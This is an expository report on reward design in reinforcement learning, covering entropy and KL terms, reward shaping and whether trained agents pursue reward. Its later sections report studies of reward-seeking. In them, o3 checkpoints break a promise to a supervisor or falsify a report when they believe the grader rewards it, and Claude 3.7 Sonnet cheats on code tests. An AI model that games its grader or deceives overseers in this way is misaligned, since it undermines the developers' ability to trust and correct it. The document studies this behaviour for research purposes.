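# Should Rewards Depend on an Agent's Own Policy or Only on Outcomes?

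## What a reward can depend on

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its later actions bring more reward. The objective is the quantity the algorithm is meant to maximize. In most of the theory, the objective is only the expected total of the rewards, and each reward depends on what happened, such as whether the robot delivered the parcel or the program won the game.

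Many objectives in use have further terms. Some reward the agent for choosing at random. Others penalize it for moving away from a fixed earlier policy, or penalize a language model for what it writes while it reasons. To decide whether such a term belongs in an objective, one first needs to know what the term is a function of. Terms with similar formulas can depend on different things, and the ordinary theory covers only some of these terms.

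### A robot at a fork

A delivery robot stands at a fork in a warehouse with a parcel for a shelf. It can reach the shelf in two moves by the left corridor or three by the right, counting the turn into the corridor. The robot receives a reward of 1 on the move that brings the parcel to the shelf and 0 on every other move. It has never been in the building's stairwell, which is behind a door that the staff keep locked.

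Each situation the robot can be in is a state, and the moves available to it there are its actions. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Under one possible policy, the robot turns left at the fork with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Inside the corridors, it can only go forward. A policy covers every state, so it also includes the stairwell, where it might have the robot stop and wait or carry on down.

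A history, or trajectory, is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run, such as (fork, left, short corridor, forward, shelf). The robot here observes its state directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) treats this as a simplification of the general case, in which an agent has to work out the state from partial and noisy observations.

The policy and the environment together determine how likely each history is. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) write a history's probability as the probability of the starting state, multiplied at each step by the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state. The warehouse itself has no randomness, so the policy above gives the left-hand history a probability of 0.8 and the right-hand one 0.2. These two probabilities are the policy's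 distribution over histories.

The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, does the shrinking:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy interprets γ intuitively, as if the run had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.9, the left-hand history has a return of 0.9, because its reward comes on the second move, and the right-hand history has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. The policy that goes left with probability 0.8 has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Always going left gives the highest possible expected return, 0.9.

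### Why people expect rewards to depend on outcomes

The usual justification for this set-up is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. He wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...".

That sentence doesn't strictly rule out a signal that depends on the policy, but the word "received" suggests a number that comes from outside the agent, and the standard formalism defines reward that way. In Murphy's account of the Markov decision process, the textbook model of an agent in an environment, the reward comes from the environment, not the agent. In most of the literature, he adds, the reward depends on the current state and action, or on those and the next state, so the policy π is not an input.

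In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give a more principled reason. They look for axioms on preferences under which the hypothesis is true. They define a goal as a preference over histories, or over distributions of histories when chance is involved, and they rank policies only by the distributions the policies produce. Abel and colleagues had earlier defined a goal as an ordering over policies. Bowling and colleagues object that defining a goal as behaviour leaves an intelligent agent too little to work out, because if the goal already consists of the right policy, the agent only has to execute or re-express it.

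This argument seems right about a goal that specifies the policy outright, but it is much weaker against an objective that consists mostly of outcomes plus a small policy term. A robot told to deliver parcels and to keep some randomness at forks still has to work out how to find the shelf.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the reward hypothesis as a dogma of the field, alongside the habit of modelling environments rather than agents, which it calls the environment spotlight. The two dogmas probably support each other, because a theory that models the environment in detail and the agent hardly at all can base rewards on many outcomes but on little else.

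### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random a choice is. For a policy π in a state s it is

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the available actions and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. A robot that always turns left has entropy 0 at the fork. The 0.8 policy has −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.179 + 0.322, or about 0.500. A robot that goes left and right equally often has ln 2 = 0.693, the most that two actions allow.

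At each state the agent visits, an entropy bonus adds to the reward the entropy of the agent's choice multiplied by a temperature α. With α = 0.1, the 0.8 policy scores 0.882 + 0.050 = 0.932, while the always-left policy has zero entropy and still scores 0.900. The bonus therefore ranks the 0.8 policy higher, although it delivers the parcel later on average.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL divergence for short, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π and a reference policy ρ it is

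KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / ρ(a|s)].

If the reference policy goes left and right equally often, the 0.8 policy's divergence from it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if π ever takes an action that ρ never takes. It is also asymmetric, so swapping π and ρ changes the result to 0.223.

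A KL penalty subtracts from the reward β times the policy's divergence from a reference policy, which is often the model before reinforcement learning. With β = 0.1, the 0.8 policy scores 0.882 − 0.019 = 0.863. The always-left policy has a divergence of 0.693 and scores 0.900 − 0.069 = 0.831, so the less efficient robot again scores higher.

The entropy of an agent's choices is different from the entropy of the states it visits, which is high when the agent spreads its time evenly over the environment. A robot that tours a whole building on a fixed route has high state entropy, but its choices have none. If it instead picks at random between two doors into the same small room, its choices are random but its state entropy is low. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), by Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, concerns the entropy of visited states. From here on, "entropy bonus" means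 a bonus for random choices.

### Five things a term can depend on

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared seventeen ways of specifying an objective according to which rankings of policies each can express. Their comparison, with a level added for the agent's internal workings, gives a scale for classifying any reward term.

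A simple reward term depends only on the *final state*. The robot gets 1 if the parcel is on the shelf when the run ends. With no discounting, it gets the same reward for delivering the parcel through either corridor.

A reward term can depend on the *history*, such as a penalty for every move or for knocking over a ladder on the way. Murphy gives the example of an agent told to shear a sheep for wool in the video game Minecraft. A single frame rarely shows whether the agent has done it, so the developers of the MineDojo system trained a reward model that takes in the last several frames. Bowling and colleagues note that a designer can always convert a score on whole histories into step-by-step rewards by making each reward the change in the score after that step. Computing these rewards may require a complete memory of the run, but it doesn't require knowledge of the policy.

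An outcome-only reward depends only on the history, or on some part of it such as the final state. The history includes the agent's actions. In work on language models, "outcome reward" often has the narrower meaning of a score for the final answer alone.

Other objectives depend on the *probability distribution over histories*, so they can't be evaluated from a single run. Suppose the staff want the robot to take the left corridor at least half the time and do not care how much more often it does. Subramani and colleagues use a similar threshold to show the limits of scoring histories one at a time. A score on histories can encourage going left only if the left-hand history scores higher than the right-hand one. But then the expected score keeps rising until the robot always goes left, so going left half the time is no longer optimal, even though it meets the staff's objective.

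Entropy and KL terms also depend only on the distribution over histories, even though their formulas contain π. Subramani and colleagues prove that two policies that depend only on the current state produce the same distribution over histories exactly when they agree in every state that either of them ever visits. An entropy bonus adds up entropies over visited states only, so the distribution over histories determines its value.

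The *whole policy* includes behaviour in states that the agent never reaches. Suppose two robots have identical probabilities at the fork, but in the stairwell one would stop and the other would carry on down and fall. As long as the door stays locked, they produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so no reward on histories can distinguish them. Neither can the one-half threshold or the entropy bonus. Subramani and colleagues show that only an objective that is a function of the policy itself can separate such a pair. To compute one, the designer has to query the policy by feeding it the picture that the camera would send from the stairwell and recording the action probabilities, without sending the robot there. This takes little compute with a neural network, but the designer has to think of the stairwell first. Only a reward on the whole policy can depend on dispositions,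 meaning what an agent would do or is inclined to do even in situations that do not arise.

Finally, a reward can depend on the *implementation*, meaning the network's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). Two networks can have different weights but give the same action probabilities in every state. All seventeen formalisms in the comparison rank policies, so none can rank one of these networks above the other. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of a network's weights, can penalize one more than the other.

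Each level includes the simpler ones before it. For example, a reward that depends on the final state also depends on the history. The distinction that matters for choosing an objective is between rewards that depend only on the history and rewards that depend on the distribution over histories. With the second kind, the same history can score differently under different policies, which is what makes a term policy-dependent.

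### Expected reward is linear; entropy and KL terms are not

Linearity gives a mathematical way to draw the line. Suppose the staff toss a fair coin before each run to decide whether to load a policy that always goes left or one that always goes right. Over many runs, half the histories go left and half go right, as they would under a single policy that chooses 50/50 at the fork. An objective is linear in the distribution over histories if its value for this mixture is the average of its values for the two policies.

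| Choice at the fork | Expected return | "Left at least half the time" | Entropy | KL from a 50/50 reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.900 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Always right | 0.810 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Average of those two | 0.855 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 50/50 policy | 0.855 | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |

The bottom two rows agree only in the expected return column. They agree there for any reward on histories, because an expectation is the sum of each history's score weighted by its probability.

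Researchers usually state the result in terms of the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy takes each action in each state. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) write expected return as the sum of reward times occupancy over all state-action pairs. They also multiply by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking and is left out here. The robot earns a reward only for the last move in each corridor. Under the 0.8 policy, that move has an occupancy of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the short corridor and 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162 in the long one, which add up to 0.882, as before.

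*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of occupancy measures that policies can attain as a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Ordinary reinforcement learning is then a linear programme, because it maximises a linear function over this polytope. Such a function always reaches its maximum at some corner. For the robot, the corners are "always left" and "always right". More generally, as Zahavy and colleagues note, for every reward on states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

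An entropy bonus makes the objective a non-linear function of the occupancy measure. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the entropy term as a function of that measure and proves that its negative is strongly convex, which means curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere. A KL penalty is non-linear for the same reason. It equals minus the entropy of π, minus the average of ln ρ(a|s). The part with ρ is an ordinary reward, a fixed number for each action in each state, so all the non-linearity comes from the entropy. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) lists two related measures, the negative entropy of the occupancy measure, used for exploration, and its KL divergence from an expert's occupancy measure, used for imitation. Both are also convex.

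A fixed reward cannot in general replace an entropy objective. Zahavy and colleagues point out that any fixed reward has a deterministic best policy, while sometimes no deterministic policy is best for an entropy objective. They therefore change the reward during training. After each round, a second algorithm recomputes the rewards from the agent's average occupancy so far, and the agent trains against the new ones. If the agent has mostly gone left, for example, the reward for going right increases in the next round. The average of the policies over many rounds converges on the best policy for the entropy objective. This method can reuse ordinary algorithms, but it needs a reward that keeps changing in response to the agent's own past behavior.

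The distinction is easy to miss in practice because a program can add an entropy bonus one action at a time, as a term −α ln π(a|s) in each action's reward, and in a training log the resulting numbers look like any other reward. With α = 0.1, the 0.8 policy adds 0.022 for a left turn and 0.161 for a right turn, which averages 0.050, the same bonus as before. But the 50/50 policy adds 0.069 for the same left turn. The left-hand history therefore scores 0.922 under the 0.8 policy and 0.969 under the 50/50 policy, although the robot did the same thing in both cases.

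### Where familiar terms fall

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the history is the finished text. The policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

| Term | What fixes its value | Can one history score differently under two policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Action cost | The history | No |
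| Length penalty | The history | No |
| Penalty on written reasoning | The history | No |
| Entropy bonus | The distribution over histories | Yes |
| KL penalty | The distribution over histories, given a reference policy | Yes |
| Penalty on activations | The implementation | Yes, and two networks with one policy can differ too |

Penalties on actions are ordinary rewards, though people sometimes mistake them for judgements on the policy because they concern what the agent does rather than what it achieves. A penalty of 0.05 per move lowers the return of the left-hand history from 0.9 to 0.805, whichever policy produced it. Similarly, a length penalty depends only on the number of tokens in one text, even if the designer hopes it will make the model concise.

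The entries for entropy and KL assume that the designer measures them along the agent's own runs, as is usual. A designer could instead compute the KL divergence on a fixed list of inputs, including some that the agent would never meet. The formula would be the same, but the term would also depend on how the agent would behave on those inputs, so it would count as depending on the whole policy. Classifying the term in a given piece of code therefore requires checking which inputs the code uses.

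A penalty on written reasoning is an outcome-only reward in the sense above, and is linear in the distribution over histories. Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The model samples the tokens of this reasoning from its policy one by one, just as it samples the tokens of the answer, and both become part of the history. Formally, then, the reasoning is as much the agent's behaviour as the answer is, although it is natural to think of it as internal to the agent. The penalty applies a test to the text, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a second model that checks for a plan to cheat, and subtracts points based on the result. Two models that write the same text therefore lose the same number of points, however different they are otherwise.

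A designer who penalises plans to cheat seldom cares about the text for its own sake. The designer hopes to change the model's inclination to cheat, which the text may reveal. The difference between what the term penalises and what the designer wants to change is greater here than for any other term in the table.

A penalty on activations, the network's internal numbers, also targets the model's disposition. It might use a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise, for instance, deception from those numbers. Such a penalty can distinguish two models that produce identical text. Experiments are needed to find out whether the probe's output tracks the disposition any better than the text does, because classifying rewards by what they depend on cannot settle that question.

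### Three readings of a term

Knowing what a term depends on doesn't settle whether to include it, because designers add the same formula for different reasons. Belomestny and colleagues present entropy and KL terms as regularisation that steadies the optimisation, encourages exploration and makes training less likely to settle on a poor deterministic policy. A designer of security robots might want the same entropy bonus because burglars can exploit a predictable patrol. Any term can be read in three ways, and each reading raises its own question.

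- Shaping: the term changes the training reward to make learning easier. Is the best policy still the same with the term as without it?
- Part of the goal: the designer wants what the term measures for its own sake. Would the designer accept worse results in exchange for more of it?
- Oversight of dispositions: the term is a check on what the agent would do, or is inclined to do, beyond what it has done. Does the term respond to the disposition, or only to signs that can change while the disposition stays as it was?

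## Is the term only a training aid?

Designers often defend an extra term as a training aid, included only because it helps the agent learn. This defence holds if the best policy is the same with or without the term, or if the term has vanished by the end of training. Otherwise, the term has changed the target of training, whatever the designer intended.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

The warehouse robot gets no reward until the parcel reaches the shelf, so at first it learns nothing from its move at the fork. A designer might add small rewards for progress, but an agent can sometimes earn more by collecting those than by finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly.

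Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of progress reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, with later rewards discounted as usual, these extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

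The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the +γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T moves, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero in an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

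For the robot, suppose the potential is 0.5 at the fork, 0.8 in the short corridor, 0.6 and then 0.8 in the two stretches of the long corridor, and 0 at the shelf. With γ = 0.9, the extra rewards are:

| Route | First move | Second move | Third move | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.22 | −0.80 | none | −0.50 |
| Right | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.80 | −0.50 |

The robot now gets a useful signal on its first move, since turning left earns 0.22 and turning right only 0.04. But the return falls by 0.50 on both routes, from 0.90 to 0.40 on the left and from 0.81 to 0.31 on the right, so going left is still better by 0.09.

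The potential of 0 at the shelf matters. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions, and that the standard way to ensure this is to set the potential to zero at every final state. Suppose a run could also end at a charging dock one move from the fork, and the designer gave the dock a potential of 2. Driving there would earn 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the robot would abandon the parcel.

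The potential can change during training, as long as the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the one that was current when it arrived. However, the starting value Φ(s₀) must be the same for all the policies being compared. If the designer made the potential a function of the policy, −Φ(s₀) would differ between policies and could change which one is best.

Potential-based shaping affects an agent's learning much as a good first guess would. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with each Q-value raised by the state's potential.

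Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that adding any other kind of reward for transitions between states changes the best policy in at least one environment. Jenner and colleagues show that this remains true even if the designer knows which transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it reaches. A different term may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. For example, the left corridor is still best with the penalty of 0.05 per move. But the designer has to check, because the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

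### An entropy bonus changes the best policy

The converse applies to rewards for transitions, so it doesn't cover an entropy bonus, whose value depends on the policy. We can check the bonus separately with a single choice between two actions, where one action is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and the temperature α is 1.

An agent that always takes the better action has an entropy of 0 and scores 1. An agent that takes it 73.1% of the time earns an average reward of 0.731 and has an entropy of 0.582, so it scores 1.313. The second agent scores higher despite earning over a quarter less reward, so the bonus fails the test.

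The figure of 73.1% is the best possible under this objective. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the general solution for a single choice, in which each action's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward divided by α. A smaller α reduces the loss but never removes it:

| α | Probability of the better action | Reward lost | Upper bound on the loss |
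|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.119 | 0.347 |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.069 |

A KL penalty has the same problem. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that either entropy regularization or a KL penalty can change the optimal policy to one that is not optimal for the original reward.

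### How much reward the bonus can cost

The upper bound in the last column follows from a short argument. Let π* be the policy with the highest expected return, and let π_α be the policy with the highest expected return plus bonus. By definition,

return(π_α) + bonus(π_α) ≥ return(π*) + bonus(π*).

A bonus is never negative, so the inequality still holds without the last term. The return lost, return(π*) − return(π_α), is therefore at most the bonus that π_α collects. With |A| actions available, the entropy at each step is at most ln|A|, and the discounted steps add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so

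return lost ≤ α ln|A| / (1 − γ).

*Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) gives the bound in this form. It rules out a large loss when α is tiny, but it is often very loose. For the robot with α = 0.1, it allows a loss of 0.693 out of a best possible return of 0.9. The robot's best response to the bonus is to go left 71.1% of the time, which reduces its return by only 0.026 because the fork is the only place where it has a choice.

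For a language model, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens writes 1,000 tokens, with no discounting. The sum over steps is then 1,000 instead of 1/(1 − γ), and with α = 0.001 the bound is 11.5. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the bound alone doesn't rule out losing the entire reward.

Designers accept some loss because the bonus can make training much faster. In *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) studied a widely used family of algorithms, assuming that the agent can evaluate its policy exactly. Without the bonus, the number of updates known to guarantee a value within ε of the best is proportional to 1/ε. With it, the number grows only with log(1/ε), so each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same number of updates. But the algorithm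 then converges on the best policy for the reward plus the bonus, rather than the reward alone. At a fixed learning rate, the number of updates is also proportional to 1/α, so halving α roughly doubles the training time, though it also halves the bound on the loss.

### Shrinking the bonus to zero

Many designers start with a large α and reduce it during training, which is called annealing. For the single choice, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* notes that the bias disappears as the temperature goes to zero, and the table above shows how quickly. Annealing also works for shaping rewards that don't come from a potential. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes an earlier method that preserves the best policy by repeatedly lowering the weight on the shaping reward until it reaches zero.

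An annealed bonus passes the test because it has vanished by the end, even though it fails at every earlier point in training. This only works if α reaches zero and training continues long enough afterwards. If a schedule stops at α = 0.01 "for stability", the bonus is still part of the final objective. The final value of α in the training log is therefore better evidence of whether the bonus was removed than the description of the method. An entropy term that an algorithm uses only when it updates the policy, and leaves out of its value estimates, is also still part of the final objective.

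When several policies are equally good, the bonus can also affect which one the robot ends up with, even after it is annealed to zero. If the two corridors were the same length, any mixture of left and right would be optimal for the delivery reward. With any positive α the best mixture is 50/50, and the robot would have no reason to change it once the bonus was gone. This wouldn't reduce the reward, but it might be a problem for a designer who wanted predictable routes.

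### Penalties on distance from the previous policy

Some algorithms, the best known being trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), limit how far the policy can move in one update. These limits resemble the KL penalties that keep a model close to a fixed reference policy, but they measure distance from the policy as it was just before the update, so the test gives a different result.

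Take again the choice between actions worth 1 and 0. In each round, let the agent maximize its expected reward minus its KL divergence from some reference policy. Cen and colleagues give the update rule for the case where the reference is the previous policy, and note that TRPO carries out a version of it when the policy is a simple table. With these rewards, every round multiplies the odds of the better action by e, about 2.72. If the agent starts at 50/50, the probability of the better action goes as follows:

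| Round | Reference is the previous policy | Reference is always the 50/50 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 73.1% |

The two columns match in the first round. After that, the moving reference moves with the agent towards the better action, while the fixed reference permanently keeps the agent's probability of choosing that action at 73.1%.

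This holds generally because KL divergence and its slope are both zero when two policies are equal. Once the policy stops changing, it equals the previous policy, so the penalty no longer affects the update. Such a term is strictly a training aid, since it changes the size of the steps but not the policy they lead toward. The agent may still fail to reach that policy if it never takes the better action, because this update multiplies the action's current probability, which is zero.

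To classify a KL term in someone's code, one has to know which reference policy it uses and how often the code replaces that policy.

### When a different reward serves the designer better

The test assumes that the agent will eventually find the best policy for its reward. Real agents have limited memory and planning time, and their models of the world are faulty. They may achieve the designer's goal better with a different reward.

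In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the agent's own reward, which the agent tries to maximize and which has adjustable parameters θ. They define the optimal reward problem as finding the θ for which the agent's behaviour produces the highest objective return. This definition does not require the two rewards to have the same best policy.

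They tested the idea on a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The bird plans a fixed number of moves ahead. Food is never more than six moves away, so a bird that plans six moves ahead can always see it. With a shorter horizon, the bird often sees no reward in any direction, so the designer's reward gives it no reason to go one way over another.

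Sorg and colleagues let such birds adjust their own reward, guided by the number of worms they ate. In one version, the bird could learn to value places it hadn't visited recently. Birds that planned three to five moves ahead then reached the best possible rate of eating, while those that planned as far ahead with the unaltered reward did significantly worse. The bird that planned six moves ahead gained nothing from a changed reward.

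A term that fails the test can therefore still be a good training aid in a looser sense, but the designer needs different evidence for it, namely how well the agent achieves the designer's goal with and without the term. Whether the term helps also depends on the agent's limits, as the result for the six-move bird suggests, so a bonus that helped a weak agent may be useless or harmful to a more capable successor.

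### Does the trained agent pursue its reward?

So far, this report has discussed which policy is best for a given reward. What an agent will pursue after training on that reward is a separate question. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that people routinely confuse the two. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and so "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He mentions reward shaping as the most prominent exception to the common view that a reward encodes how much its designer values each state and action.

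Turner's main example is an agent whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. While the agent does this, its network is processing facts about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the agent later learns that the button exists, he sees no reason why it should want to press it, since thoughts about the button did not produce its past rewards.

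Turner argues that selecting for high reward needn't produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner also points out that the theorems showing that certain algorithms converge on the reward-maximizing policy rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

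In a review posted under Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agreed that it isn't true by definition that a trained agent maximizes reward. He later clarified that he still considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely, and cited the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had cheated on the tests meant to check its code. Turner also describes a disagreement with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had told a workshop that trained policies would by default maximize reward even outside their training conditions. Another commenter suspected a misunderstanding, because training does search for a policy with high reward, whether or not that policy itself aims for reward.

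I accept that last distinction, so Turner's logical point seems right to me, but his prediction is weaker for language models. A model trained on much of the internet already has the concept of a grader before reinforcement learning begins, so reward can strengthen thoughts about graders. Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not understood this at the time, and that experiments would have to settle the question.

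### An experiment on reward-seeking

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published such an experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to measure because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader and developer agree.

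The researchers therefore made the grader and the developer disagree. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that favoured one way of writing a loop in Python and a developer that favoured another. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no examples to imitate. If each copy then wrote loops in the style that the grader in its documents favoured, the model was following the grader.

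Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The developer's opposite preference also had to be included, because in early trials with only the grader's preference, models inferred that if the grader liked a style, the users probably did too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They used three harmless features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Testing three features on six pairs of parties, in two directions per pair, took 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader over each of the other parties rose during the run. Preferences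 changed little in pairs that didn't include the grader. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some others.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
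|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the group's post on the study, gives a simpler example from a late checkpoint. When a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

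The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in its ordinary version and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and only 15 in the version trained to cheat.

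These numbers are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more responsive to its grader, contrary to what Turner expected in 2022. But the o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training that a released model receives. The results also don't show that any of the models values reward for its own sake. A model that pleases the grader to avoid being modified would fit the definition too, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

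The invented documents changed only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is awkward for a designer who relies on a training aid. An annealed term has no weight in the final objective, but a model that has learned to follow its grader might keep acting on the term as long as it believes the grader still applies it.

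## Can the term be part of the goal?

Some designers want the randomness itself. The designer of the security robots might accept slower rounds to make them less predictable. An entropy bonus changes the best policy, but this designer prefers the changed policy, so the change is not an objection to the bonus. A different objection is that the usual axioms of rational choice theory imply that a mixture of two options is never better than the better option, so anyone who prefers the mixture seems to be making a mistake.

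### Four axioms and a utility

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for preferences over lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes. In the warehouse, the outcomes might be a parcel arriving today, arriving tomorrow, or getting lost. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise.

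- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

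The usual defence of independence treats the lottery as having two stages. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes a case in which someone has already tossed the coin that decides between C and the other branch, but has not yet revealed the result. If the coin came up for C, the choice between A and B makes no difference. If it didn't, the person choosing gets A or B and should want the better one, so the chance of getting C gives no reason to reverse the preference between them.

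Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Their proof constructs the function. Suppose "today" has a utility of 1 and "lost" has a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as "tomorrow". If that gamble has a 90% chance of "today", then "tomorrow" has a utility of 0.9. An even chance of today or tomorrow then has a utility of 0.95, which is between the two. A mixture's utility is always the probability-weighted average of its options' utilities, so it can never exceed that of the best option.

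### From a utility to a reward for each step

These axioms are enough to justify a score on whole histories. Most algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and Bowling and colleagues found the extra condition that justifies one. Let t be a single step (an observation and an action), and let t·A be the lottery A with that step placed in front of it. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, holds if each step t has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B, these two lotteries are equally good:

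[1/(1 + γ(t))] t·A + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B

[1/(1 + γ(t))] t·B + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

The axiom is easier to read in terms of utilities, where it becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

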